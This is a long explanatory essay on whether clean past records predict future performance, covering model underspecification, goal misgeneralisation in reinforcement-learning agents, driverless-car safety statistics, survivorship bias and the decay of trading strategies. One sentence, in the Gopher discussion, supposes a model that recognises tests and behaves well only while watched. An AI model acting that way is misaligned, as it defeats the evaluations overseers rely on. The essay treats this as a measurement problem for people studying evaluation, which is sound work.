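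Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, which is the ordinary effect of distribution shift. The spread between copies is evidence of underspecification. Its standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 10 points, although nobody could have told them apart by their original scores. On the distorted images, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a copy's original score and its stress-test score. On ObjectNet and the images with altered brightness, however, the copies were nearly as alike as on the original photographs, so the record constrained some kinds of behaviour much more than others.

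A different kind of failure affects every copy in the same way. Researchers found that a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict cancer in the old photographs, so training favoured any model that used them. With underspecification, training doesn't favour the bad model over the good one, and chance determines which one the developers get.

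Some of the spread between copies can come from the test itself. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,000 copies of a small language model on a task with sentence pairs. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.21. This can't explain the spread on the pixelated images, because with ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, random errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. It is more of a concern for D'Amour and colleagues' medical example, in which ten copies of a model looked for eye disease in retinal photographs. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, but there were only 287 of these. A statistical test still put the probability of such a large difference arising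 by chance at 0.7%.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different variants and do about equally well on British people. Their accuracy on British people had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their accuracy on people from other backgrounds, so choosing the model with the best record on the first group would have been hardly better than choosing at random for the second.

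McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then swapped subjects and objects, asking for example whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would get 50%. Many copies had apparently learned to accept any second sentence made only of words from the first. This shortcut rarely fails on ordinary text, so it barely lowered scores on the usual test.

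The copies' parameters differed in a way that their scores did not show, and someone could have measured the difference without the swapped sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues. They grouped models together when it was possible to move from one model's parameters to another's without passing through much worse models. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting the models by their success on the difficult sentences.

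### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still dodging the enemies skilfully.

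During training, heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward, so the agent's scores could not show which it had learned to do. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, but even a million more of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for failures in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a skilled agent can do more harm.

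When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and changing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent still tended to head for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

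The remedy also requires someone to think of moving the coin. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake if the designers wanted lines but not if they wanted yellow things, and they never had to decide which in order to train the agent.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also reports a mild case in Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Gopher received worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the computer first asked the user for their values. When a later problem had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a question anyway, such as what the value of 6 was. A more serious ambiguity arises if a model can recognise that it is being tested, because a model that always behaves well would then have the same record as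 one that behaves well only in tests.

### How much a clean record can rule out

A single well-chosen test could expose the fault in these examples, but rare random failures may take a long time to appear even when people know exactly what to look for.

Consider a system that fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

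(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 clean trials it gives an upper bound of 5%, and the exact figure is 4.9%. If p were above the bound, the chance of 60 clean trials would have been less than 5%. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to do this. If one person died, the required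 distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has covered almost the first of these distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach 95% confidence. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, so a separate death rate can't be calculated from them.

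The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger, because they are more common. Waymo's rates imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 13% of the human rate. The evidence varies between cities, three of which had no such crashes.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
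|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three records are clean, but the one in Atlanta proves little, since human drivers would have had a 15% chance of matching it.

These are Waymo's own figures, but the company takes the crashes from reports that US regulators require and publishes enough detail for others to check. Waymo points out that police records miss some human crashes, and it does not correct for this in its serious-injury figures, so the comparison may understate its advantage. The rule of three, however, could overstate Waymo's safety because it treats every mile as a trial of the same driver. Each software update changes the driver slightly, so a fault in the newest version might have been present for only a small part of the 271 million miles.

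### A strategy that usually looks safe

A fund that reports monthly provides only 60 trials in five years. Take a strategy that gains 1 in a month with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 120. Someone who sells insurance against market crashes has returns of roughly this kind. The average monthly result is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 120 = −0.21.

The chance of 60 months without a loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the people who run this losing strategy for five years will have a perfect record. The returns on a perfect record don't vary, so its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite if the risk-free rate is zero, but the strategy's true annual ratio is −0.06.

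This result can occur without anyone searching through many strategies or leaking information. The record is correct on average across everyone who might run the strategy, but most individual records are too good by 1.21 a month, and the others are far too bad. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for lopsided returns, can't fix this because it estimates their shape from the same record, and a clean record doesn't contain the loss.

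The strategy would break even at a monthly loss chance of one in 121, or about 0.8%. After five clean years the upper bound on that chance is 4.9%, and bringing it down to the break-even point would take 361 clean months, about 30 years. A sound version that lost 120 only once in a thousand months would earn 0.88 a month on average. Its chance of five clean years is 94%, compared with 55% for the losing version, so five clean years multiply the odds in favour of the sound version by only 1.7. An investor would learn far more from the insurance contracts, which set out how much the seller could have to pay.

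### Bayesian inference from failure-free operation

Engineers who approve safety-critical software have a similar problem and also use evidence from outside the record, such as how carefully the developers designed and checked the program. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with a clean record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few experts can honestly supply one, so Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the method considers every complete prior consistent with the expert's beliefs and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

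Strigini and Povyakalo studied one such case in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). An expert has confidence q that a program has no faults and will never fail, but has no opinion about how often it would fail if it did have faults. The program has handled n demands without failing. If a faulty version fails with probability p on each demand, then

Pr(no failure in the next m demands) = [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ].

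The conservative answer uses the value of p that makes this probability lowest. That value is intermediate, since a program with a high p would probably have failed already and one with a very low p probably won't fail soon. For large n, the guaranteed probability depends only on q and on how long the future period is compared with the past one.

| Length of future operation | Guarantee if q is 50% | Guarantee if q is 90% |
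|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the past | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Same as the past | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times the past | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 90% |

A long clean record gives strong assurance about a short future period, but it adds almost nothing to the expert's initial confidence about a much longer one. If that initial confidence, q, is zero, the method guarantees nothing, because the record could have come from an unreliable program that was extremely lucky. The initial confidence has to come from something other than the record.

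The first row of the table suggests a cautious way to introduce a new system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a plan for driverless cars, developed by Bishop and colleagues, who call it confidence bootstrapping. A company begins with limited operation, and each clean stage justifies a somewhat larger one.

This version of the method assumes that p never changes. The software, the mix of roads and the traffic must stay the same, and one failure must not make another more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the last requirement by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. That allows for clustered failures but not for a move to a new city. If there is a 5% chance that conditions will change, and nobody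 knows how the system would then behave, the worst case is that it would certainly fail. The guarantee then falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, and no amount of failure-free operation under the old conditions could raise it above 95%.

### Records that depend on survival

Some failures destroy the record along with the system. If a stock market returns 5% in an ordinary year but has a 2% chance each year of a revolution that wipes out its investors, its true average return is 2.9%. About 36% of such markets will survive 50 years, each with a record of 5% a year. A historian who studies only the survivors will overestimate the return by 2.1 percentage points, even if all her figures are accurate.

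In *Survival* (1995), Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross argued that this survivorship bias could help to explain why US shares appear to have earned so much more than safe investments, since economists study the US market partly because it survived. The bias can also create a false relationship between risk and return. If the yearly chance of a revolution were 4%, a market would have to return about 7.2% in ordinary years to have the same true average, 2.9%, as a safer market that returns 5% in ordinary years. Investors who compared only surviving markets would wrongly conclude that taking more risk had paid.

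Researchers can often correct this by finding the missing cases. Carhart included mutual funds that had shut down, and historians can add the Russian stock market, which closed in 1917, and the Chinese one, which closed in 1949.

### The anthropic shadow

No one can add the missing cases to the record if the failures would have killed everyone who might have studied them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the risk of natural disasters large enough to end humanity. If a recent impact had wiped out our ancestors, no geologists would exist to find the crater. The paper's term for this unobservable part of the possible past is the anthropic shadow.

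In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that humanity exists today, the probability that there was an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues treat that factor as the amount by which people who rely on the historical record would underestimate the danger. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that the past provides no basis for confidence about disasters that would certainly kill everyone.

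The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this calculation leaves out half the evidence. Frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone by now, so humanity's survival is evidence that they are rare. An example with 11 periods, one eruption and Q = 0.1 lets us compare the two effects.

| | If P is 1/11 | If P is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
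| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Among survivors, a history with one eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 as if it is 1/11, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower figure by a factor of about 72. In general, the chance of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is highest when P = k/n, so the best-supported estimate of P is the observed frequency, whatever the value of Q.

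The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence, given that they couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas compares two ways of studying the Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow the diet learns nothing from their long lives, because he would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. A researcher who picks ten young people on the diet at random, and finds that all of them reach 100, has strong evidence for it. Investors who study only surviving markets are like the first researcher.

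Thomas argues that humanity's position is different by imagining a woman on Mars, where there are no deadly eruptions. She could have seen life on Earth end, so for her its survival is ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. A man on Earth can know everything she knows about Earth's history. He knows only one thing more, that he is the one on Earth, and Thomas argues that this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a related objection with an imaginary planet whose sky colour depends on past catastrophes. Once its inhabitants know the history of those catastrophes, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

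Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and he acknowledges that this premise is controversial. On some rival theories, people should first reason as if they didn't know who they were, and finding out would then favour hypotheses on which fewer people exist. That could change the estimated chance of an eruption even for the woman on Mars. But these theories would also affect ordinary reasoning about coin tosses whenever a toss influenced the size of the population, which is a considerable drawback. Some writers still accept the shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* infers from it that a catastrophe may be long overdue and that small human actions could trigger one. If Thomas is right, the shadow cannot support these conclusions.

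According to Thomas, people can apply the rule of three to their own species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which puts the rate of natural extinction below about one in 67,000 a year. This bound covers only dangers that were present throughout that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without ending humanity, which shows only that the yearly risk of their doing so is below about 3.7%.

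## How much of the fall in trading returns is inflation and how much is change

Trading strategies produce returns every day, so researchers have been able to compare thousands of past records with later results. Performance nearly always falls. Economists who have studied many of the same strategies disagree about how much of the fall comes from inflated records and how much from changing conditions.

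### The size of the fall

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading program and test it on past prices. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these programs with how the same programs did on at least six months of later prices. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

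That figure is weaker evidence against the backtests than it seems, because six months is a very short test. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the programs' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier shrinkage example, even sound five-year backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for programs whose authors had run more backtests, which is better evidence of inflation. Keeping the luckiest of many versions would produce this pattern, while there is no obvious reason a change in the market would hurt heavily tested programs more. But authors may also have run more tests on complicated programs, which could be fragile for other reasons.

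Investment banks sell ready-made strategies to pension funds and other large investors, usually on the basis of a backtest. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises research by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez on 215 such strategies from 17 banks. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live periods 4.6 years. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%. Only 18 strategies did as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios.

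Ordinary random error is too small to explain this fall. Under the assumptions of the shrinkage example, a record of 10.7 years has a weight of 0.73, so an investor should expect a fall of about 27% from random error alone. The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Complex rules have more settings to adjust, so this again suggests that trying many versions inflated the records.

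A larger and newer collection of strategies suggests that the timing of the launch is another cause. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) studied 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, using data from his employer, an asset manager. With every strategy's returns scaled to a volatility of 10% a year, the average strategy earned 4.1% in the twelve months before its launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after (Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10).

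Liu also sorted the strategies by how well others of the same general type had done in the year before launch, compared with their long-run average. Strategies launched after the worst years for their type improved by 0.8 points, while those launched after the best years declined by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Launch dates did not coincide with peaks in the strategies' own returns, so the banks don't seem to have picked the best moment for each one.

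This pattern fits both explanations, since one year of returns can't show whether all strategies of one type were lucky together or had higher expected returns that later declined.

Liu goes further and concludes that backtests mostly reflect these general conditions and contain little information about skill. Each extra point of return before launch was associated with 0.137 points more afterwards, but only 0.034 when he measured later returns against similar strategies. Only the first figure uses returns scaled to a common volatility, so part of the difference may come from the units. One of his regression coefficients also has the opposite sign to the one he describes. Neither problem affects the simple averages before and after launch.

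### Before and after publication

Academic predictors of share returns allow a cleaner split, because the data in the original study end some years before the study is published. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff used this gap in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They followed 97 published predictors and found that returns were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that earned 1.00% a month in the original data would therefore earn 0.74% a month between the two dates and 0.42% after publication.

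Inflation comes from luck in the original data, so it should disappear as soon as those data end and cause no further fall in returns when the article is published. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute the further 32-point fall to investors who read the research and trade on it.

McLean and Pontiff call the 26% an upper bound on the effect of data mining, the search through many candidate predictors for one that works. Academics usually circulate a study and present it at conferences long before publication, so part of the 26% may come from investors who were already trading on it. McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell less for predictors concentrated in shares that are costly to trade, as one would expect if traders were competing away the easiest profits.

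The 26% is an upper bound on inflation only if conditions did not improve between the two dates. If they did, the improvement would have hidden some of the inflation, and the true figure could be higher. The 32 points also include the effect of anything unrelated to the article that lowered returns in the later years, such as cheaper trading.

### Signs of overfitting and signs of arbitrage

Another approach is to ask which predictors' returns fall most. If inflation is the main cause, returns should fall most for predictors that look overfitted, meaning that researchers fitted them too closely to chance patterns in the original data. If trading is the main cause, returns should fall most for predictors that investors can easily exploit with a lot of money, a practice economists call arbitrage.

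In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 published factors from US data up to 2014. They kept the 60 that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original sample period. After publication, the ratios fell by 43% on average. They then tested how well a factor's characteristics explained the size of its fall.

| Characteristic | Variation in the fall that it explains alone |
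|---|---|
| Publication date | 31% |
| Dependence on the most profitable 0.1% of positions each month | 14% |
| More than two operations in the formula | 11% |
| Size of the companies sold short | 11% |
| Size of all the companies traded | 10% |
| Sensitivity to leaving out a random tenth of the shares | 7% |
| How easily investors can trade the shares | 6% |

Factors published later fell further, with each year adding about five percentage points of the original ratio to the expected fall. This could mean that researchers had used up the real predictors and were finding more false ones, or that hedge funds had become quicker to copy new research. When Falck and colleagues combined the variables, publication date explained 30% of the variation in the fall, signs of overfitting explained another 15%, and signs of arbitrage added almost nothing.

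This is evidence that overfitting explains why some factors fell more than others, but it doesn't show that overfitting caused most of the average fall. If investors had copied every factor and reduced each one's return by a third, arbitrage would have caused a large average fall without explaining any of the differences between factors. Falck and colleagues also tested more signs of overfitting than of arbitrage, and they acknowledge that they may have missed important signs of either.

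Whether a factor had weak statistical evidence in the original data explained only about 1% of the variation in the share of returns that factors later lost. This fits poorly with the overfitting account, under which factors with weaker evidence should lose a larger share because luck probably contributed more to their original returns.

The timing of the decline is ambiguous too. Average performance began to weaken about a year and a half before publication, which fits McLean and Pontiff's point that investors read early versions of papers. Falck and colleagues think the decline may have been too fast for new money to have caused it. Falck and Rej work for the investment firm Capital Fund Management, so they have some practical knowledge of how quickly funds act on research, but their paper has no data on how much money investors put into each factor.

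### Returns in other countries

Most of the original studies used only US shares. There is no reason to expect a pattern that arose by chance in US prices to appear in Korea or Canada, so returns in foreign markets can roughly supply the missing estimate of true past performance. In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets. The United States was the only country with a reliable decline in returns after publication. They conclude that the predictors mostly reflect real pricing errors, which last longer in other countries because trading against them is harder there.

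The lack of a decline abroad is weaker evidence than it appears, because overfitting to US data would also produce a decline only in the United States. Nobody had searched the foreign data for these patterns, so the returns there were not inflated. How much the predictors earned abroad in the first place matters more.

Falck and colleagues compared factors' Sharpe ratios in eight markets outside the United States between 2002 and 2018 with their original US ratios. On average, a factor's ratio abroad was only 11% of the original. Much of the shortfall comes from the smaller number of shares in the foreign groups, which averaged about 440, compared with about 4,700 in the US data. Spreading a strategy over fewer shares makes its returns more variable, which lowers the ratio.

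Falck and colleagues corrected for the number of shares in two ways. The simpler method assumes that the Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of shares, and it raises the average from 11% to 41%. The second method estimates the effect of size by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of shares, and it raises the average to 73%. The apparent loss is therefore 59% with the first correction and 27% with the second. Neither figure measures only inflation, because investors had already read about many of the factors by 2002 and could have traded on them worldwide.

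### Predictors that nobody had published

If publication causes part of the fall, returns on unpublished predictors should fall less. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built 29,315 such predictors by combining 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, into ratios, such as the change in one item divided by the previous year's value of another. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected every ratio that was statistically significant over the same years as the original study, which gave about 6,000 ratios to compare with each published predictor.

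After the original data ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the mined ones kept 51%. Predictors backed by years of economic research and peer review therefore did hardly better than those found by a mechanical search. The mined predictors lost about half of their returns even though no one had published them.

Chen and colleagues ran the same search on meaningless data, forming 3,160 strategies from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for instance by buying shares whose symbol starts with A and selling short those whose symbol starts with B. Some of these strategies also did well in the original years, but the average return of those strategies afterwards was about zero, as we would expect if their earlier returns were pure inflation. The accounting ratios kept half of their returns, so many of them must have measured something real.

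The similar falls seem to contradict the 32 points that McLean and Pontiff attribute to informed trading, but two explanations would reconcile them. The search may have inflated the mined predictors' past returns more than those of the published ones, offsetting any benefit from traders not knowing about them. Or traders may have reduced their returns indirectly. The best mined ratios belonged to a few themes that academics also wrote about, such as how fast a company invests or how many new shares it issues. An investor who trades on a published measure of investment moves the prices of many of the same shares that an unpublished measure would select.

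In this group of studies, the history of those themes is the best evidence of change. Chen and colleagues ranked the accounting items by how well ratios built from them had predicted returns between 1963 and 1980, and took the top twenty. From 1981 to 2004 these earned on average 104% of their earlier returns, so 24 years of new data showed no sign of inflation. From 2005 to 2022 they earned only 40%. Averaging each item over 65 ratios had probably removed much of the luck, and the twenty items overlap, so they amount to fewer than twenty independent tests. But if the 1963–1980 figures had been inflated, returns would have fallen short from 1981, so inflation can't explain a fall that began more than twenty years later.

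Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the published predictors when their regressions allowed for different dates. The table shows the changes in return, as percentages of the original average, for predictors that the original articles did not explain as a reward for risk.

| Dates allowed for | After the original data end | Further change after publication | Further change after 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
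| End of data | −42 | | |
| End of data and publication | −25 | −21 | |
| End of data and 2004 | +1 | | −60 |

The middle row roughly reproduces McLean and Pontiff's split. In the last row, allowing for lower returns after 2004 eliminates the fall at the end of the original data. But the estimate of +1 has a standard error of 14.5, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −28 to +29. That range includes inflation of a quarter, which is close to McLean and Pontiff's upper bound.

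None of these regressions controls for publication and 2004 together, so they can't separate the effect of academic articles from that of the internet, faster computers and cheaper trading. Academics had published most of the profitable themes by 2004, so investors gained the knowledge and the means to use it at around the same time. Both effects are change rather than inflation, but they lead to different forecasts. A fund with a secret predictor could expect to keep most of its return if publication caused the fall, but secrecy would help much less if the cause was faster and cheaper trading.

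A drop after 2004 would also help explain why publication date was such a strong predictor for Falck and colleagues. A factor published in 1990 had fourteen good years before the drop, while one published in 2008 had none. The 2008 factor's record after publication would look worse even if researchers had overfitted both equally and investors had ignored both articles.

Returns on the 36 predictors explained as a reward for risk fell by 71% after the period covered by the original data, compared with 42% for the others. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the 71% fall itself is not in doubt. If shares earn more because they are riskier, investors who learn this have no reason to compete the extra return away, so either the explanations were wrong or the risks faded.

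### A cryptocurrency test in real time

All of these studies look back at strategies whose results were already available. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed a set of AI trading methods and then collected new results. It began with 32 methods, of which 24 used machine learning to predict the returns of ten large cryptocurrencies and buy the most promising. The others used reinforcement learning or language models. The researchers trained the machine-learning methods on data from 2021 to 2023, chose their settings on 2024 data and ran backtests on 2025 data. From 4 June to 21 September 2026, they ran 14 of the methods in paper trading, in which an exchange processes orders at current prices with imaginary money.

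In the 2025 backtests, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money, although Bitcoin lost 7.6% that year. Eight of them went on to paper trading, including the seven with the highest returns. The researchers also reran the backtest on the same months as the paper trading, so the fall in returns can be measured in stages.

| Eight machine-learning methods | Median return |
|---|---|
| Backtest, 2025 | 36.0% |
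| Backtest, June–September 2026 | −17.4% |
| Paper trading, June–September 2026 | −9.8% |

Returns had already fallen in the second row, where only the months differed. Delays and worse prices when placing orders can't have caused the fall, since the simulation leaves them out. The median was also better in paper trading. Across the 14 methods, the simulated and paper returns for the same months differed by 6.25 points on average, and paper trading gave the higher return for ten. The largest gap, 26 points, was for the language model Qwen. Yu and colleagues averaged three backtests for each language model because its answers vary between runs, so part of that gap may be chance.

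Selection can explain some of the fall. The median 2025 return was 21.3% for all 24 machine-learning methods and 36.0% for the eight selected. If all 24 had been equally good and differed only by luck, selecting these eight would have inflated the median by about 15 points. The drop in the simulation was 53 points, although the 2025 figure covers a full year and the 2026 figure covers less than four months.

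The other methods moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that the market changed. The six that went on to paper trading had lost about 30% at the median in 2025 but then gained 13.2%, while Bitcoin rose by 30.4%. A method that did badly in a falling market may do better in a rising one. But luck could also have affected whole groups of methods at once. All the machine-learning methods used the same 52 measures and the same ten currencies, so they probably made many of the same bets. If so, 23 profitable backtests may provide little more evidence than two or three.

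The test also lasted only 109 days. At a volatility of 45% a year, which is typical of these methods, the return over that period has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Averaging eight methods that make similar bets reduces this only a little.

Trading with real money provided even less evidence of skill. Yu and colleagues tested the four methods with the best paper-trading results relative to Bitcoin and reported on four weeks of live trading, from 24 August to 21 September. The median return was −0.6%, while Bitcoin gained 11.6%. Only Qwen made a profit, returning 3.7%, compared with 10.1% in paper trading over the same weeks. The difference between intended and actual order prices was about six times as large as in paper trading, which may explain part of the gap in returns. But returns at this volatility have a standard deviation of about 12 points over four weeks, so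 the live results are very weak evidence of which methods have skill.

### Data that would separate the causes

The easiest improvement would be to track the strategies that were not chosen. Yu and colleagues could run the 16 remaining machine-learning methods on the 2026 months without placing any trades. If those methods also went from profit to loss, selection among the 24 could not be the main cause of the fall in returns. If they still earned about as much as before, a change in the market would be an unlikely cause.

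The same comparison would work for banks, which test many strategies and launch only some. Liu points out that outsiders never see the rejected ones. Suppose all the candidates in a bank's files had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.5 in their backtests and 0.2 on later data, while the launched ones fell from 1.0 to 0.3. Luck roughly cancels out across all the candidates, so their average fall of 0.3 is an estimate of the effect of changing conditions. The launched strategies fell by 0.7, and the remaining 0.4 is inflation from choosing the best backtests. The calculation assumes that changing conditions affected launched and rejected strategies equally, and that the bank kept the first version of each candidate, before anyone adjusted it to fit past data.

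Separating the effect of publication from that of other changes would take an experiment. Researchers could deposit new predictors in a sealed archive, publish a random half and hold back the rest for ten years. Inflation and general changes in the market would affect both halves equally on average, so any extra fall in the published half would measure the effect of publication. Investors would still reduce the returns of some secret predictors by trading on similar published ones, as they may have done with the mined ratios, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of publication.

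## Whether the best model on past data stays best on new data

Past scores can still identify the best model when every model's score falls on new data, as long as the ranking stays the same. But rankings can change even when the average score doesn't. If three models get 90%, 85% and 80% of old cases right, then 80%, 85% and 90% of new ones, the model with the best record is the worst on new data. Machine-learning researchers have tested whether scores carry over and whether rankings do, using thousands of models.

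### What theory guarantees

The best-known theoretical result, by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and several colleagues, limits how much worse a model can do on new data. Let S be the source of the old cases and T the source of the new ones, and write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for a model h's error rates on each. Let H be the set of models under consideration, such as every possible setting of one kind of neural network. Then

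ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The term d measures how much the two sources differ, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. Any two models give different answers on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of models in H, is ½d. Estimating d requires only the inputs, because one can see whether two models disagree without knowing the correct answers.

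The term λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any single model in H achieves. It is large if no model in H can do well on both sources.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On new cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new cases is at most ½d higher than on old ones. On old cases they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The error rate of h on new cases is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

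Nobody can check λ without labels for the new cases. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the new data, the photographs stay the same, so d is zero. But a model that is wrong on a fraction e of the old labels is wrong on 1 − e of the new ones, so the two error rates add up to 1 for every model. λ is therefore 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. In NIST's digit experiment, the error rates of the classifier trained on students' digits add up to about 7.3% across the two groups, so λ was at most about 7.3% for this kind of classifier. NIST could know this only because it had labels for both groups.

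The bound is even weaker for rankings. The same argument works in reverse, so a model's old and new error rates can differ by up to ½d + λ in either direction. If that sum is 10 points, a model with 5% error on old cases could have 15% on new ones, while a model with 12% could improve to 2%. The old ranking is certain to hold only when two models' old error rates differ by more than 20 points, and choosing between models that far apart is rarely difficult.

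### New test sets for old benchmarks

Model rankings have often carried over to new data much better than the theory guarantees. For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten kinds of object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions.

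Every model did worse on the new photographs, by about 10 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but their ranking hardly changed. The table shows five of the more than 60 ImageNet models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Original rank | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
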